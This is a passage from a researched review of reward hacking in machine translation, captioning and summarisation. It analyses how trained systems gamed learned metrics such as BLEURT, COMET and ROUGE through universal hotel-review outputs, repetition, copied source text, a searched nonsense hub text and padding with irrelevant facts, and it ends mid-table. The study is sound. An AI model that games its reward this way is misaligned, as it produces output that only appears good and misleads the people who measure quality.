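Shorter output accounts for some of the gain from alignment. BLEU depends on the share of the output that matches the reference, so cutting the output from 79 tokens to 65 without losing a match would raise spBLEU from 13.0 to about 15.8. The other 3.7 points require more matches. The reward never uses the references, so closer agreement with them is reasonable evidence that the translations improved.

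The model that learned to imitate the best of 32 drafts optimised the same reward more mildly than reinforcement learning did. It achieved 70% of the reinforcement-learning gain in spBLEU but only 36% of the gain in xCOMET and in MetricX. Reinforcement learning may have kept raising the learned metrics after real improvement had slowed. It may also have been better at eliminating outputs in the wrong language, which sharply lower the learned metrics.

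### The effect of the alignment weight

Liu and colleagues chose the weight of 20 by training the model with six different weights and evaluating each version on a validation set. They used MetricX with references for this evaluation, so its scores are not identical to the training reward.

| Weight on F1 | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
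| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 gives the best xCOMET score and 80% of the improvement in spBLEU. Raising the weight from 5 to 20 adds another 1.4 points of spBLEU but worsens the scores on both learned metrics. The best weight is 0, 5 or 20, depending on the metric. Liu and colleagues chose the weight by spBLEU because training on a learned metric can inflate scores on similar ones, and because they consider spBLEU more reliable for languages with little data. These reasons are sound, but spBLEU scores good translations too low when their wording differs from the reference.

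At a weight of 25, all three scores fall. spBLEU was even lower at weight 0, although Liu and colleagues call the result at 25 the worst on every metric. This resembles overoptimisation, because increasing the proxy's weight first improves and then worsens a measure that was not part of the reward.

Comparing different weights on F1 differs from the usual test for overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed and measured quality as the model moved away from its starting point, whereas here the proxy changes with each weight. GRPO also rescales the rewards in every group, so a larger weight on F1 shifts the balance from MetricX towards alignment but does not by itself mean stronger optimisation.

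The drop is also surprisingly abrupt. Successive increases in the weight changed spBLEU by +5.4, +0.9, +0.3, +0.2 and then −3.1 points. Gradual overoptimisation would normally begin with a small decline. A sudden drop could occur if some flawed kind of output raised the total reward only above a certain weight. For example, an output that raises F1 by 0.2 gains 4 points at weight 20 and 5 at weight 25, just enough to offset the penalty for a major error.

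But MetricX fell by only 0.08 between these weights, so major errors that it detects cannot have become common. Widespread repetition is therefore unlikely too, since the metric detected duplicates well when it had a reference. Stiff, literal wording would fit the figures better, because it could lower spBLEU substantially without MetricX penalizing it as an error.

The training run may also simply have gone wrong, since reinforcement learning can be unstable and Liu and colleagues report one run per weight. *GDPO* (2026) shows that GRPO loses information when it normalises a sum of several rewards, and reports that normalising each reward separately prevented a training collapse on mathematics problems. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds that a reward on a large scale can dominate the normalisation. Raising the weight increases the scale of the alignment term, but a step from 20 to 25 is small, so this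 alone would probably cause a gradual change.

The average F1 at each weight would help distinguish these explanations. If F1 rose at a weight of 25 while the other scores fell, the model was probably gaming alignment, but if F1 fell too, the training run probably failed. Liu and colleagues report neither F1 nor output lengths at this weight. They also had human ratings only at a weight of 20, so the decline in the learned metrics between 5 and 20 could be a real loss of quality or just less inflated scores.

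### Did the translations really improve?

Liu and colleagues checked the finished system with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model that had not been used in the reward. They gave it the source text, a human reference and the translation, and asked for a score from 0 to 100. The average rose from 57.25 for the starting model to 67.03 for WALAR. On the rubric, 66 means a good translation with only minor issues.

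Part of the rise comes from the language check, since outputs in the wrong language received the minimum score here too. If the shares in the ablation table apply to these outputs, correcting the language of about 3% of them would add roughly 2 points. Length bias in Gemini is unlikely to explain the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the longer of two equally good translations 58% to 59% of the time, and WALAR's outputs are shorter than the starting model's.

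The human evaluation covered two language pairs. Native speakers saw one translation from each system in random order and could call them equal.

| Direction | WALAR better | Equal | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijani to Portuguese | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| English to Kannada | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues do not report how many sentences or annotators these figures are based on. With 100 sentences, the result for Azerbaijani would be unlikely to arise by chance, but with 50 it easily could. The result for Kannada is much clearer and would be convincing even with 50 sentences.

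Both checks compare WALAR with the untrained model, so they support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of the alignment term. To isolate it, a person or Gemini would have to compare WALAR with the version that uses only MetricX and the language check. That comparison would also show whether spBLEU or xCOMET better measures what alignment contributed.

### What a second imperfect proxy buys

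Combining two proxies helps only if they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate the benefit for judges whose errors all have the same variance σ². If two such judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their average score is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If the two scores' errors are independent, averaging the scores halves the error variance. The paper's upper limit on how far the best-scoring of several drafts can be overrated then falls by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls by only 13%, and if they are identical, it doesn't fall at all.

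Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an output by 3 points, they give it the same scores as an output that really is 3 points better. Detecting the error requires outside information, which in WALAR comes from the language-identification program during training and from references during evaluation.

The formula treats errors as random, but training can push a model toward particular ones. For WALAR, a list of how each part of the reward responds to different bad outputs is more informative. Some entries for the alignment score follow from that score's own formula and have not appeared in training.

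| Output | MetricX | Alignment F1 | Language check and masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation into the wrong language | Can score high | Scores high | Blocks it |
| Source text repeated | Can score high | Scores high | Blocks it |
| A few source words copied | Not reported | Scores too high | Removes the gain |
| Content added | Can score high | Lowers the score | No effect |
| Content left out | Can score high | Lowers the score | No effect |
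| Translation given twice | Scored high in the smallest model | Can rise under the published formula | No effect |
| Subject and object swapped | Not reported | No change | No effect |

Alignment is most useful against additions and omissions, where it penalises outputs that MetricX can overrate. It does not protect against output in the wrong language or a copied source, and it introduced a new problem with single copied words that needed a separate fix. The larger models did not give translations twice even with MetricX alone, so the absence of repetition under WALAR does not show that the combined reward prevents it.

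Combining more similar proxies also helps less when they share weaknesses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that using groups of reward models reduced gaming but did not eliminate it, because the models in each group made similar errors. Groups whose models differed from the start of pretraining worked better than groups whose models differed only in their final training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators eventually became less accurate at mathematics while its reward continued to rise.

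MetricX predicts human ratings, while WALAR's aligner matches words, so they differ more than two copies of one reward model do. But both rely on multilingual language models, which is probably why neither penalises translations in the wrong language.

A designer cannot use the correlation between two proxies' scores to judge how different their errors are. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, combine a quality-estimation metric with a meaning-similarity score to discourage fluent but unfaithful translations. The two scores correlate at 0.53, which the paper presents as evidence that they complement each other. But two scores also correlate because both track quality. If each had a correlation of 0.73 with quality and their errors were independent, the scores would still correlate at 0.53. Estimating how much their errors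 overlap requires human ratings of the same translations.

Where reference translations exist, other measures can serve as the second proxy. Jinnai (2026), in *CAT-Translate*, notes that MetricX can give its best score to an untranslated source and tolerates added explanations, and combines it with BLEU and penalties for format and length. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) adds BLEU to a quality-estimation metric, and *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that combines MetricX with other learned judges and a measure of character overlap. Comparing the output with a reference directly penalises copying the source or writing in the wrong language, which alignment with the source cannot do. But alignment can check for missing and added content in languages where the training text has no reference translation.

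## Have other translation metrics been gamed in the same way?

Yes, and some of the failures were more extreme than any reported for word alignment. The clearest cases involve learned metrics, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. These cases also show that gaming can be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between metrics.

### Training on BLEURT

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) asked whether training on a learned metric improves translations or only produces meaningless text with inflated scores. They used BLEURT, which compares a translation with a human reference and doesn't use the source sentence. Their system produced ten candidates for each source sentence, and training made the candidate with the highest BLEURT score more probable relative to the one with the lowest.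 They tested four language pairs, all with English as the target language.

The wording changed most in translation from Japanese, where BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. Crowd workers who compared the trained system with the untrained one saw little difference, although a loss of eight BLEU points would normally suggest serious damage.

| Japanese to English | Trained system better | Equal | Trained system worse |
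|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 26% | 45% | 29% |
| Fluency | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Coverage (no missing meaning) | 22% | 58% | 20% |

These are majority verdicts from three workers on at most 50 sentences, so the deficit in adequacy amounts to one or two sentences. A sample this small could easily miss a real difference of 15 or 20 points, so the verdicts don't prove that quality held up, but they show no sign of the damage that BLEU alone would suggest.

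BLEU more likely fell because the system changed its wording. Its translations from Japanese differed from the untrained system's by an average of 12 tokens, in sentences of about 26 words, compared with four or five tokens for German and Russian.

Coverage improved more clearly in translation from German, where workers preferred the trained system in 23% of cases and the untrained one in 12%. For German, Russian and Japanese combined, the figures were 23% and 17%, a gap that could be due to chance. Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores fell, and judged 25 of them better and 5 worse. Picking outputs with large BLEURT gains favours the trained system, so these numbers overstate the typical effect. Even so, a translation can improve while its BLEU score drops, so a fall in a second metric is a reason to read the translations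 but doesn't prove gaming.

Two years later, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a clear case of gaming in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They trained systems on each of six metrics, in six language directions. For each source, the system generated 12 candidates, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable. In English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero.

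By then the system was producing the same German text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386. The text praises a hotel's location and helpful staff. BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. They found another kind by training a system on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. That system translated many German sentences as "Mallorca!" over and over.

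They suggest that BLEURT's problem came from training data and BARTScore's from its design. The translation system's training data contained many hotel reviews, so the system could easily learn to write them. BLEURT's training data came from similar collections, enlarged with artificial examples, which may have made the metric too lenient towards such sentences. BARTScore is based on probability, so it favours text that is easy to generate. Both explanations fit the outputs, but confirming the one for BLEURT would require retraining the metric on different data.

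Training with BLEURT led to collapse in some directions out of English, but in all three directions into English, the other learned metrics rose along with BLEURT. Shu's group translated only into English, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

To prevent the collapse, Yan's group added word-by-word information to the training objective:

L = λ L_metric + (1 − λ) L_words

L_metric is the loss based on BLEURT, and L_words measures how low a probability the system assigns to each word of the human translation. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the learned metrics rose and the word-matching metrics stayed level. Combining BLEURT with BERTScore also worked. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words much as an aligner does, but it compares the output with the reference instead of the source.

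The variety of the outputs confirms that the universal translations disappeared. Yan's group measured this variety as entropy, which for 3,003 sentences has a maximum of log₂ 3,003, or 11.55, when no two are the same. The system trained on BLEURT alone scored 6.58, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. The system trained on both BLEURT and BERTScore scored 11.55.

Word-level information may not have been essential, though, because combining BLEURT with COMET also restored full variety, and both metrics score whole sentences. COMET did not share BLEURT's tendency to score hotel reviews highly, since COMET scores had fallen below zero when the system trained on BLEURT alone.

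### Quality-estimation rewards

Quality-estimation metrics don't even have a reference translation to compare with, as BLEURT does. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that they can give wrong translations much higher scores than correct ones. In one example, a correct English translation of a Chinese heading about the rule of drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84. The same translation followed by five invented pieces of advice, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a translation into German instead of English scored 4.58.

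Their training method repeats best-of-n selection. The system drafts eight translations of each source, learns to imitate the one with the highest score, and then drafts eight more with its updated parameters. Repetition can make a rare error spread quickly. Suppose that 1% of drafts contain an error that always gets the highest score. A set of eight drafts then has a 7.7% chance of containing the error at least once. If the system imitated its selected drafts perfectly, the error would appear in 7.7% of drafts in the next round, 47% in the round after and 99% in the one after that. Real training imitates less perfectly and takes longer, but He and colleagues saw the same pattern in errors of length and language, which stayed rare through the early and middle stages and then surged.

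They tested two translation models on languages with plentiful data and languages with little. When they used one quality-estimation metric as the reward, BLEURT scores eventually fell in three of the four settings while the reward kept rising. The worst case was a version of NLLB-200 trained to translate between English, Ukrainian and Czech.

| Training | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before quality-estimation training | 59.4 | 71.2 |
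| Quality-estimation reward | 41.4 | 73.6 |
| The same reward with penalties | 65.9 | 79.3 |

The averages hide a difference between translation directions. BLEURT rose from 70.2 to 72.5 for English to Ukrainian but fell from 61.5 to 29.7 for Ukrainian to Czech. He et al. inspected the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. COMET still rose, perhaps because it is closely related to the metric used as the reward. If so, the problem affects evaluation as well as training.

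The penalties give a score of minus infinity to any draft that is in the wrong language or unusually long or short for its source, so the system imitates such a draft only if all eight drafts fail. The length rule was also meant to catch repetition and the language rule to catch copied source text, but He's group does not count copying separately.

Professional translators then compared the finished system with the model before any quality-estimation training. They judged the finished system better or equal in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese into English. Because the baseline had none of this training, the results support the method as a whole more than the penalties. He's group also warns that the rules miss invented content when the translation is a normal length, and that language identification is unreliable for very rare languages. Liu and colleagues later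 found the same failure in more languages when they trained on MetricX alone.

*Translation with Thought* (2026) trains models to reason before they translate, and adds BLEU to the reward so that training doesn't depend on one learned metric. It reports that when a COMET-type metric was the only reward, BLEU fell rapidly, which it attributes to vague paraphrases and copied source words. When the reward combined BLEU and COMET, both scores rose in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Because both scores were part of the reward, their rise is weak evidence that translation quality improved. The paper doesn't report how often the models copied source words.

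### One text that outscores a translation system

Training exposes a metric's weaknesses only if the system happens to produce errors that the metric scores highly. In *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025) searched for a weakness directly by looking for a single text that COMET would rate highly as the Japanese translation of any English sentence.

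COMET converts the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings, and a final part of the network calculates a score from the three. In such spaces, with hundreds of dimensions, some points lie unusually close to many others. Researchers call these points hubs. The search for a hub text had three steps:

1. They looked for the embedding with the highest average score over 2,074 English sentences and their Japanese references, adjusting its numbers gradually while leaving COMET unchanged. On new test sentences it scored 91.1, but an embedding found this way need not belong to any real text.
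2. They trained a second model to turn embeddings back into text, generated 1,024 candidates from the best embedding and kept the one with the highest score. It was readable Japanese but scored only 61.3.
3. They went through this text token by token, trying all 250,000 tokens in COMET's vocabulary at each position and keeping the best. After 140 replacements, no single change raised the score any further.

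The last step took less than two hours on eight graphics processors. The final text is nonsense, with fragments of Czech, Burmese, Thai and Chinese among the Japanese.

| English to Japanese, new test sentences | COMET | chrF (character overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| M2M100, translating each sentence | 71.4 | 21.4 |
| The same nonsense text every time | 79.1 | 2.7 |

M2M100 is a real translation system, though a small and fairly weak one. In English-to-German translation, a text found in the same way scored 67.8, and M2M100 scored 66.0. Deguchi and colleagues point out that the Japanese text would also have ranked above six systems in the 2023 round of the field's annual competition, but they had tuned it on that year's test sentences, which inflates its ranking.

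The abstract states that the text generalises to other language pairs. The results are weaker than that suggests. When Deguchi's group reused the English–Japanese text in three other directions, it scored between 60.7 and 63.4, below M2M100 every time. A hub text therefore depends partly on the language for which the search found it. (In a follow-up, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) extend the attack to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.)

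The attack shows that COMET's agreement with human ratings does not extend to text far from ordinary translations, a clear case of extremal Goodhart. It doesn't show that a translation system trained on COMET would produce such text. The search could try any token in any position, while a translation system starts from fluent text and moves only to outputs that it sometimes produces. When Yan's group trained on COMET from English to German, COMET rose by 13% and BLEU fell by 15%, but no universal translation appeared. A simple language check would probably reject the nonsense text, but the readable text from the second step would be harder to filter.

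### Round trips and sentence embeddings

Like alignment scores, some newer rewards measure faithfulness more directly. One compares a sentence with the result of translating it into another language and back. If the first translation omits something, the return translation has nothing to restore it from.

Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning to train NLLB models on English sentences, with no human translations. The model translated each sentence into a language such as Wolof or Central Aymara and then back into English. The reward was the chrF++ score, which measures how much the characters and words in the final English overlap with those in the original.

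Round-trip translation can detect errors that leave coverage unchanged. If a system turns "The dog does not bite the man" into a German sentence in which the man does not bite the dog, a faithful return translation will have the nouns swapped. But a system can get a perfect reward by leaving the English sentence untranslated, because there is then nothing to translate back.

Attia and Fikri say they monitored for copying and repetition, but they do not report how often either occurred. Their other results make widespread copying unlikely. They compared the translations out of English with human references, which copied English would have matched poorly, and chrF++ rose for all six languages. The average, recomputed from the scores for each language, rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the smaller model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the larger one. A separate language model also assigned the new translations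 a higher probability in five of the six languages.

Part of the explanation may be that, as they describe the method, the reward trains only the return translation, so the system gains nothing directly by copying. The outward translation improves because the two directions share parameters. Some copying is also correct. In one published example, the trained model's Wolof translation and the human reference both keep the English medical term "ankylosing".

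They also tried BLEURT as the reward for English translated back from Central Aymara. BLEURT scores rose quickly while the translations into Central Aymara collapsed. BLEURT was comparing two English texts, so it may not be safe to optimise even in English, although only directions out of English collapsed in Yan's results. The same procedure worked when the reward was a fixed formula for character overlap instead of a learned metric.

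Another way to reward faithfulness is to compare the meaning of whole sentences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, trained a language model on translation between Tibetan and Chinese. A separate network turned the output and a reference into one embedding each, and the reward depended on how similar the two embeddings were. Because such a network gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, text that mixes languages can still earn a high reward. The researchers therefore added a second reward for output that used only one script.

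Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. In the only direct comparison, where both versions also had BLEU in the reward, average similarity to the reference was 0.62 with the check and 0.23 without it. Zhang and colleagues describe the mixing as reward hacking, but the figures do not fit that description well. Similarity was part of the reward, so a system that had gamed it should have scored high, but the version without the check scored far below the starting model's 0.56. This looks more like a training failure than an exploit, unless the test used a different embedding network from the reward. Zhang and colleagues give no separate figure for copied source words.

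They call the language check a hard constraint, but their formula adds it to the similarity reward, with a weight of 1 for the check and 1.5 for similarity. An output that mixes languages can therefore still get a higher total reward if mixing raises the similarity score by more than two thirds of its range. WALAR prevents this by giving output in the wrong language a fixed minimum score.

### Updating the reward model and ranking outputs together

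Penalties and extra metrics work only against errors that designers know about or that another metric detects. A more general remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the translation system's latest output.

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to distinguish GPT-4o's translations of Chinese video subtitles from those of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It picked out GPT-4o's translation 99.5% of the time. They then kept the reward model fixed and used it to train Qwen. The reward rose steadily, but the gap in quality between Qwen and GPT-4o, as judged by GPT-4o, narrowed and then widened again. Qwen had begun to add sentences that were not in the source. The reward model's accuracy did not prevent this, because the reward model had learned only from the kinds of errors that Qwen made before training.

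RIVAL trains the two models in turn. After each round, the current Qwen translates the sources again, and the reward model learns to distinguish these new outputs from GPT-4o's. Some older outputs stay in the training data so that the reward model can still detect earlier errors. The accuracy scores here are GPT-4o's ratings, and GPT-4o's own translations score 3.99.

| Subtitles, Chinese to English | Accuracy | COMETKiwi |
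|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Trained with the original reward model | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| After one update of the reward model | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| After two updates | 3.06 | 66.49 |

The first update helped a lot. After the second, accuracy fell while the COMETKiwi score kept rising slightly, so retraining had not removed the problem. Li and colleagues suggest that a simple preference between two outputs cannot guide training reliably because there are too many possible translations. GPT-4o was also both the model to imitate and the judge, so its judgements may favour translations in its own style.

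To stabilise training, they also had the reward model predict BLEU. On English-to-Chinese news, BLEU fell over successive rounds to 30.14 without this addition and rose to 39.39 with it, while COMETKiwi ended at 71.91 without it and 72.60 with it. These results are good, but the drop after the second update occurred on subtitles, for which the paper reports no results with predicted BLEU. The news system also got worse with each round at translating between English and German, which it had not trained on.

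*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that most reward models score each translation separately. A language model used as a judge often gives several translations the same top score even when they differ in quality, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose scores are all equal. A fluent mistranslation can also look acceptable until it is compared with a better one.

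Their reward model reads the source and all the candidates together, writes a comparison, ranks them and assigns scores. The table shows how often different judges put two translations in the right order. The challenge set pairs a human expert's translation with a machine's for idioms, slang and technical terms.

| Judge | Average of six test sets | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, scoring separately | 56.2% | 51.3% |
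| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranking together | 70.1% | 88.9% |
| COMETKiwi, scoring separately | 60.2% | 46.7% |
| GRRM, ranking together | 64.4% | 73.9% |

Some of Gemini's improvement comes from breaking ties. In the challenge set, one translation is always better than the other, so the test counts every tie as wrong. The improvement still matters because GRPO cannot learn from ties.

After training with GRRM, a 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 7.5 BLEURT points and 16 points from a language-model judge across seven translation directions from English. Yang and colleagues measured these gains against a model trained only by imitation, so the gains reflect reinforcement learning as a whole as well as the new ranking method.

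Ranking translations together should make gaming harder as long as the group contains at least one sound translation to compare the others with. It offers less protection once an error has spread to every candidate. If all eight translations end with the same invented sentence, the judge can catch it only by checking them against the source. RIVAL's retraining is better suited to that situation because GPT-4o's translations remain available as a contrast.

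### Which failures can designers foresee?

Nothing in BLEURT's design suggests that a system trained on it would write hotel reviews, and nobody could have found COMET's nonsense text by reading a description of the metric. Researchers discovered these weaknesses only by training systems against the metrics or by running computer searches for flaws. After examining the faulty outputs by hand, He's group chose its penalties.

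Most ways to game an alignment score can be worked out in advance. For example, a list of the 5,000 most common English words would contain a counterpart for most words in almost any German sentence, so its coverage would be close to 1 every time. F1 rules this out, because for a six-word source at most a few words in a thousand would have a link, and precision would be close to zero. This is why TAT-R1 could include a penalty for length, and WAP a filter for copied text, without a system having to fail first.

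An alignment score depends on its links as well as its formula, however. The links usually come from a neural network, whose errors are no easier to predict than BLEURT's. WALAR's problem with copied words arose from the similarity of the network's embeddings. An aligner could also have its own hubs, odd tokens that resemble many different source words. The rule for making links determines how much a system could gain from them. A hub token can have at most one link if two words link only when each is the other's best match, but it could link to several source words under a low threshold like WALAR's.

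## Does the same thing happen outside translation?

Researchers have seen similar gaming in systems that caption images, summarise articles and answer questions. Some rewards in these fields resemble coverage and measure how much of the required content an output mentions. Systems trained on them tend to write too much. Other rewards resemble precision and measure how much of the output a source supports. Systems trained on those tend to leave out details or add safe material that nobody asked for.

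### Captions that repeat themselves

A good caption names the main objects in a picture and describes how they relate. SPICE, a metric for captions, checks this by turning the system's caption into a scene graph of objects and their relations, then comparing it with a graph built from several human captions. Grammar doesn't affect the score as long as a program can parse the sentence. SPICE matched human ratings more closely than older metrics did, and it ranked human captions above those of competing systems. On the older metrics, the winners of a 2015 competition had outscored people.

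Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, used reinforcement learning to train a captioning model on SPICE. The model wrote long, repetitive captions. It described a fire engine in one photograph as a double-decker bus, then continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" until it reached the 30-word limit. Repeating a phrase adds nothing to the scene graph but apparently doesn't lower the score, and each further phrase is another chance to match something in the human captions.

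Liu, Zhu and colleagues point out that captions people consider good get high SPICE scores, but a high score doesn't always mean the caption is good. A correlation measured on ordinary captions mostly tests whether good captions score high, because ordinary systems seldom write bad captions that do.

To fix this, the researchers added CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with the human captions. Raters then judged captions for 492 images. They found 38% of captions acceptable from a model trained only to imitate people, and 87% of human captions in a separate check. The model trained on SPICE plus CIDEr did better than the imitation model. It also beat a model trained on a mixture of older metrics by 4 percentage points, although the mixture model had scored higher on all seven measures of the public leaderboard. The researchers left the SPICE-only model out of the rating study, so the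 published evidence against it is a few examples, though clear ones.

### Summaries that match words

ROUGE, long the standard metric for summaries, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model on ROUGE-L, the version based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Five people rated each of 100 news summaries for readability and relevance from 1 to 10.

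| Training | ROUGE-1 (shared words) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on the reward alone often ended its summaries with short, broken sentences. One summary of a motor-racing report included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended in single words. It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's more readable summary scored 41.6. The fragments probably raised the score because they contained words likely to appear in a summary of that report.

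Combining the reward with imitation kept just over half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and gave the best human ratings, but it didn't make the summaries accurate. In the same example, the combined model wrote that Jenson Button was someone's team-mate in 11 races in Bahrain, which the report does not support. Neither rating directly measured accuracy. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) moved further away from word overlap. It reports that rewards based on question answering, with less weight on ROUGE, produced summaries that people found significantly more relevant.

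### Rewards learned from people

Another way to replace ROUGE is to learn the reward from human choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer. They optimised summarisation models against an early version of the reward model, with different penalties for drifting from the original model, and had people compare the results with human summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with stronger optimisation people liked them less and less while the predicted preference kept rising. Gao and colleagues later measured this pattern in detail.

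In a similar test, the researchers used either ROUGE or a reward model to select the best of up to 2,048 drafts. Quality peaked earlier and at a lower level with ROUGE. ROUGE also agreed with people less often as summaries improved. It matched their preferences on 57% of pairs of summaries from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50% of pairs from a model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

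The reward model could detect some errors that alignment scores miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Coverage, by contrast, gives "The man does not bite the dog" a perfect score. But the larger model was poor at detecting repetition. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for a smaller reward model.

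Human judges can also encourage copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes its summarisers, which were also trained on human choices, as "smart copiers". According to Stiennon and colleagues, the people who made those choices preferred copied text and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained their own judges more closely. In their larger model, the share of word pairs that matched the original post fell slightly, from 49% after imitation to 46% after training on feedback, though in the smaller model it rose from 49% to 53%. The judges' preferences therefore probably caused some of the earlier copying.

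### Do rewards for factual consistency cause copying?

A summariser can easily score well on faithfulness by copying sentences from the article, because a copied sentence is unlikely to misstate it. Similarly, an aligner will easily link a copied word to its source. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much copying alone improves faithfulness. They sorted headlines by the share of their words that came from the source text and trained one model on each quarter of the data, with no special training for faithfulness. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators judged 72% of its headlines faithful. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and annotators judged 89% of its headlines faithful.

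These models serve as a control for methods meant to improve faithfulness. One such method, which ignores training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised copying from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolating between the control models gives 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so the extra copying is enough to explain the gain. Another method, which trains only on words a factuality checker accepts, beat the control on how-to articles but not on headlines.

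Neither method used reinforcement learning, so the study doesn't show that rewards for consistency cause copying. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) tested such a reward in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. Their reward came from an entailment model, a network that estimates how likely one text is to follow from another. The reward rose with the estimated probability that the summary followed from the article, and a penalty limited how far the summarizer drifted from the starting model. Three people rated each of 100 summaries of BBC news articles. The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model with the weaker of two drift penalties.

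| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model accepts the summary | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| People find it fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| People find it covers the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 75.0% |
| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

The entailment model is far more lenient than people, but its acceptance rate and the human rating rose by almost the same amount, 31 and 29 points. Copying cannot explain much of this rise. Even on the steepest part of the control curve measured by Ladhak and colleagues, six points of extra copying correspond to less than five points of faithfulness. The comparison is rough because the articles and the rating questions differ, but the rise is much larger than five points.

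The summaries became more faithful largely by including fewer details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases, from a version trained with a stronger drift penalty, in which the entailment model's classification changed during training. In 27 of them the new summary left out a detail such as a place or time, and in 13 it used a broader description, for example that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of landing in Florida. Readers of a one-sentence summary lose little by this. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, left out much more and wrote summaries only half as long as the human ones. The researchers call this hacking the reward, which the model did by shortening its summaries rather than by copying.

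### Longer answers from language models

Language models now write answers several paragraphs long, which leaves more room for padding. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with GRPO, where the reward was the share of an answer's factual claims that a web search supported. Training raised this share from 45.0% to 69.7%, and the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

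The problem was that the model added irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, when asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes, it gave one sentence about him and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised both their share and their number again, but the preference rate fell to 36.9%. Replacing that reward with one for answers that a language model preferred to the original model's raised the preference rate to 54.4% and kept the share of supported claims at 68.1%. Human checks of the answers cost too much, so Chen and colleagues did not use them.

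The closest parallel to coverage is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. The usual reward is the share of these points that the answer covers, weighted by importance. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with this reward. They also tested an F1 reward, which combines this recall score with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. GPT-5.4 did the final grading.

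| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | |
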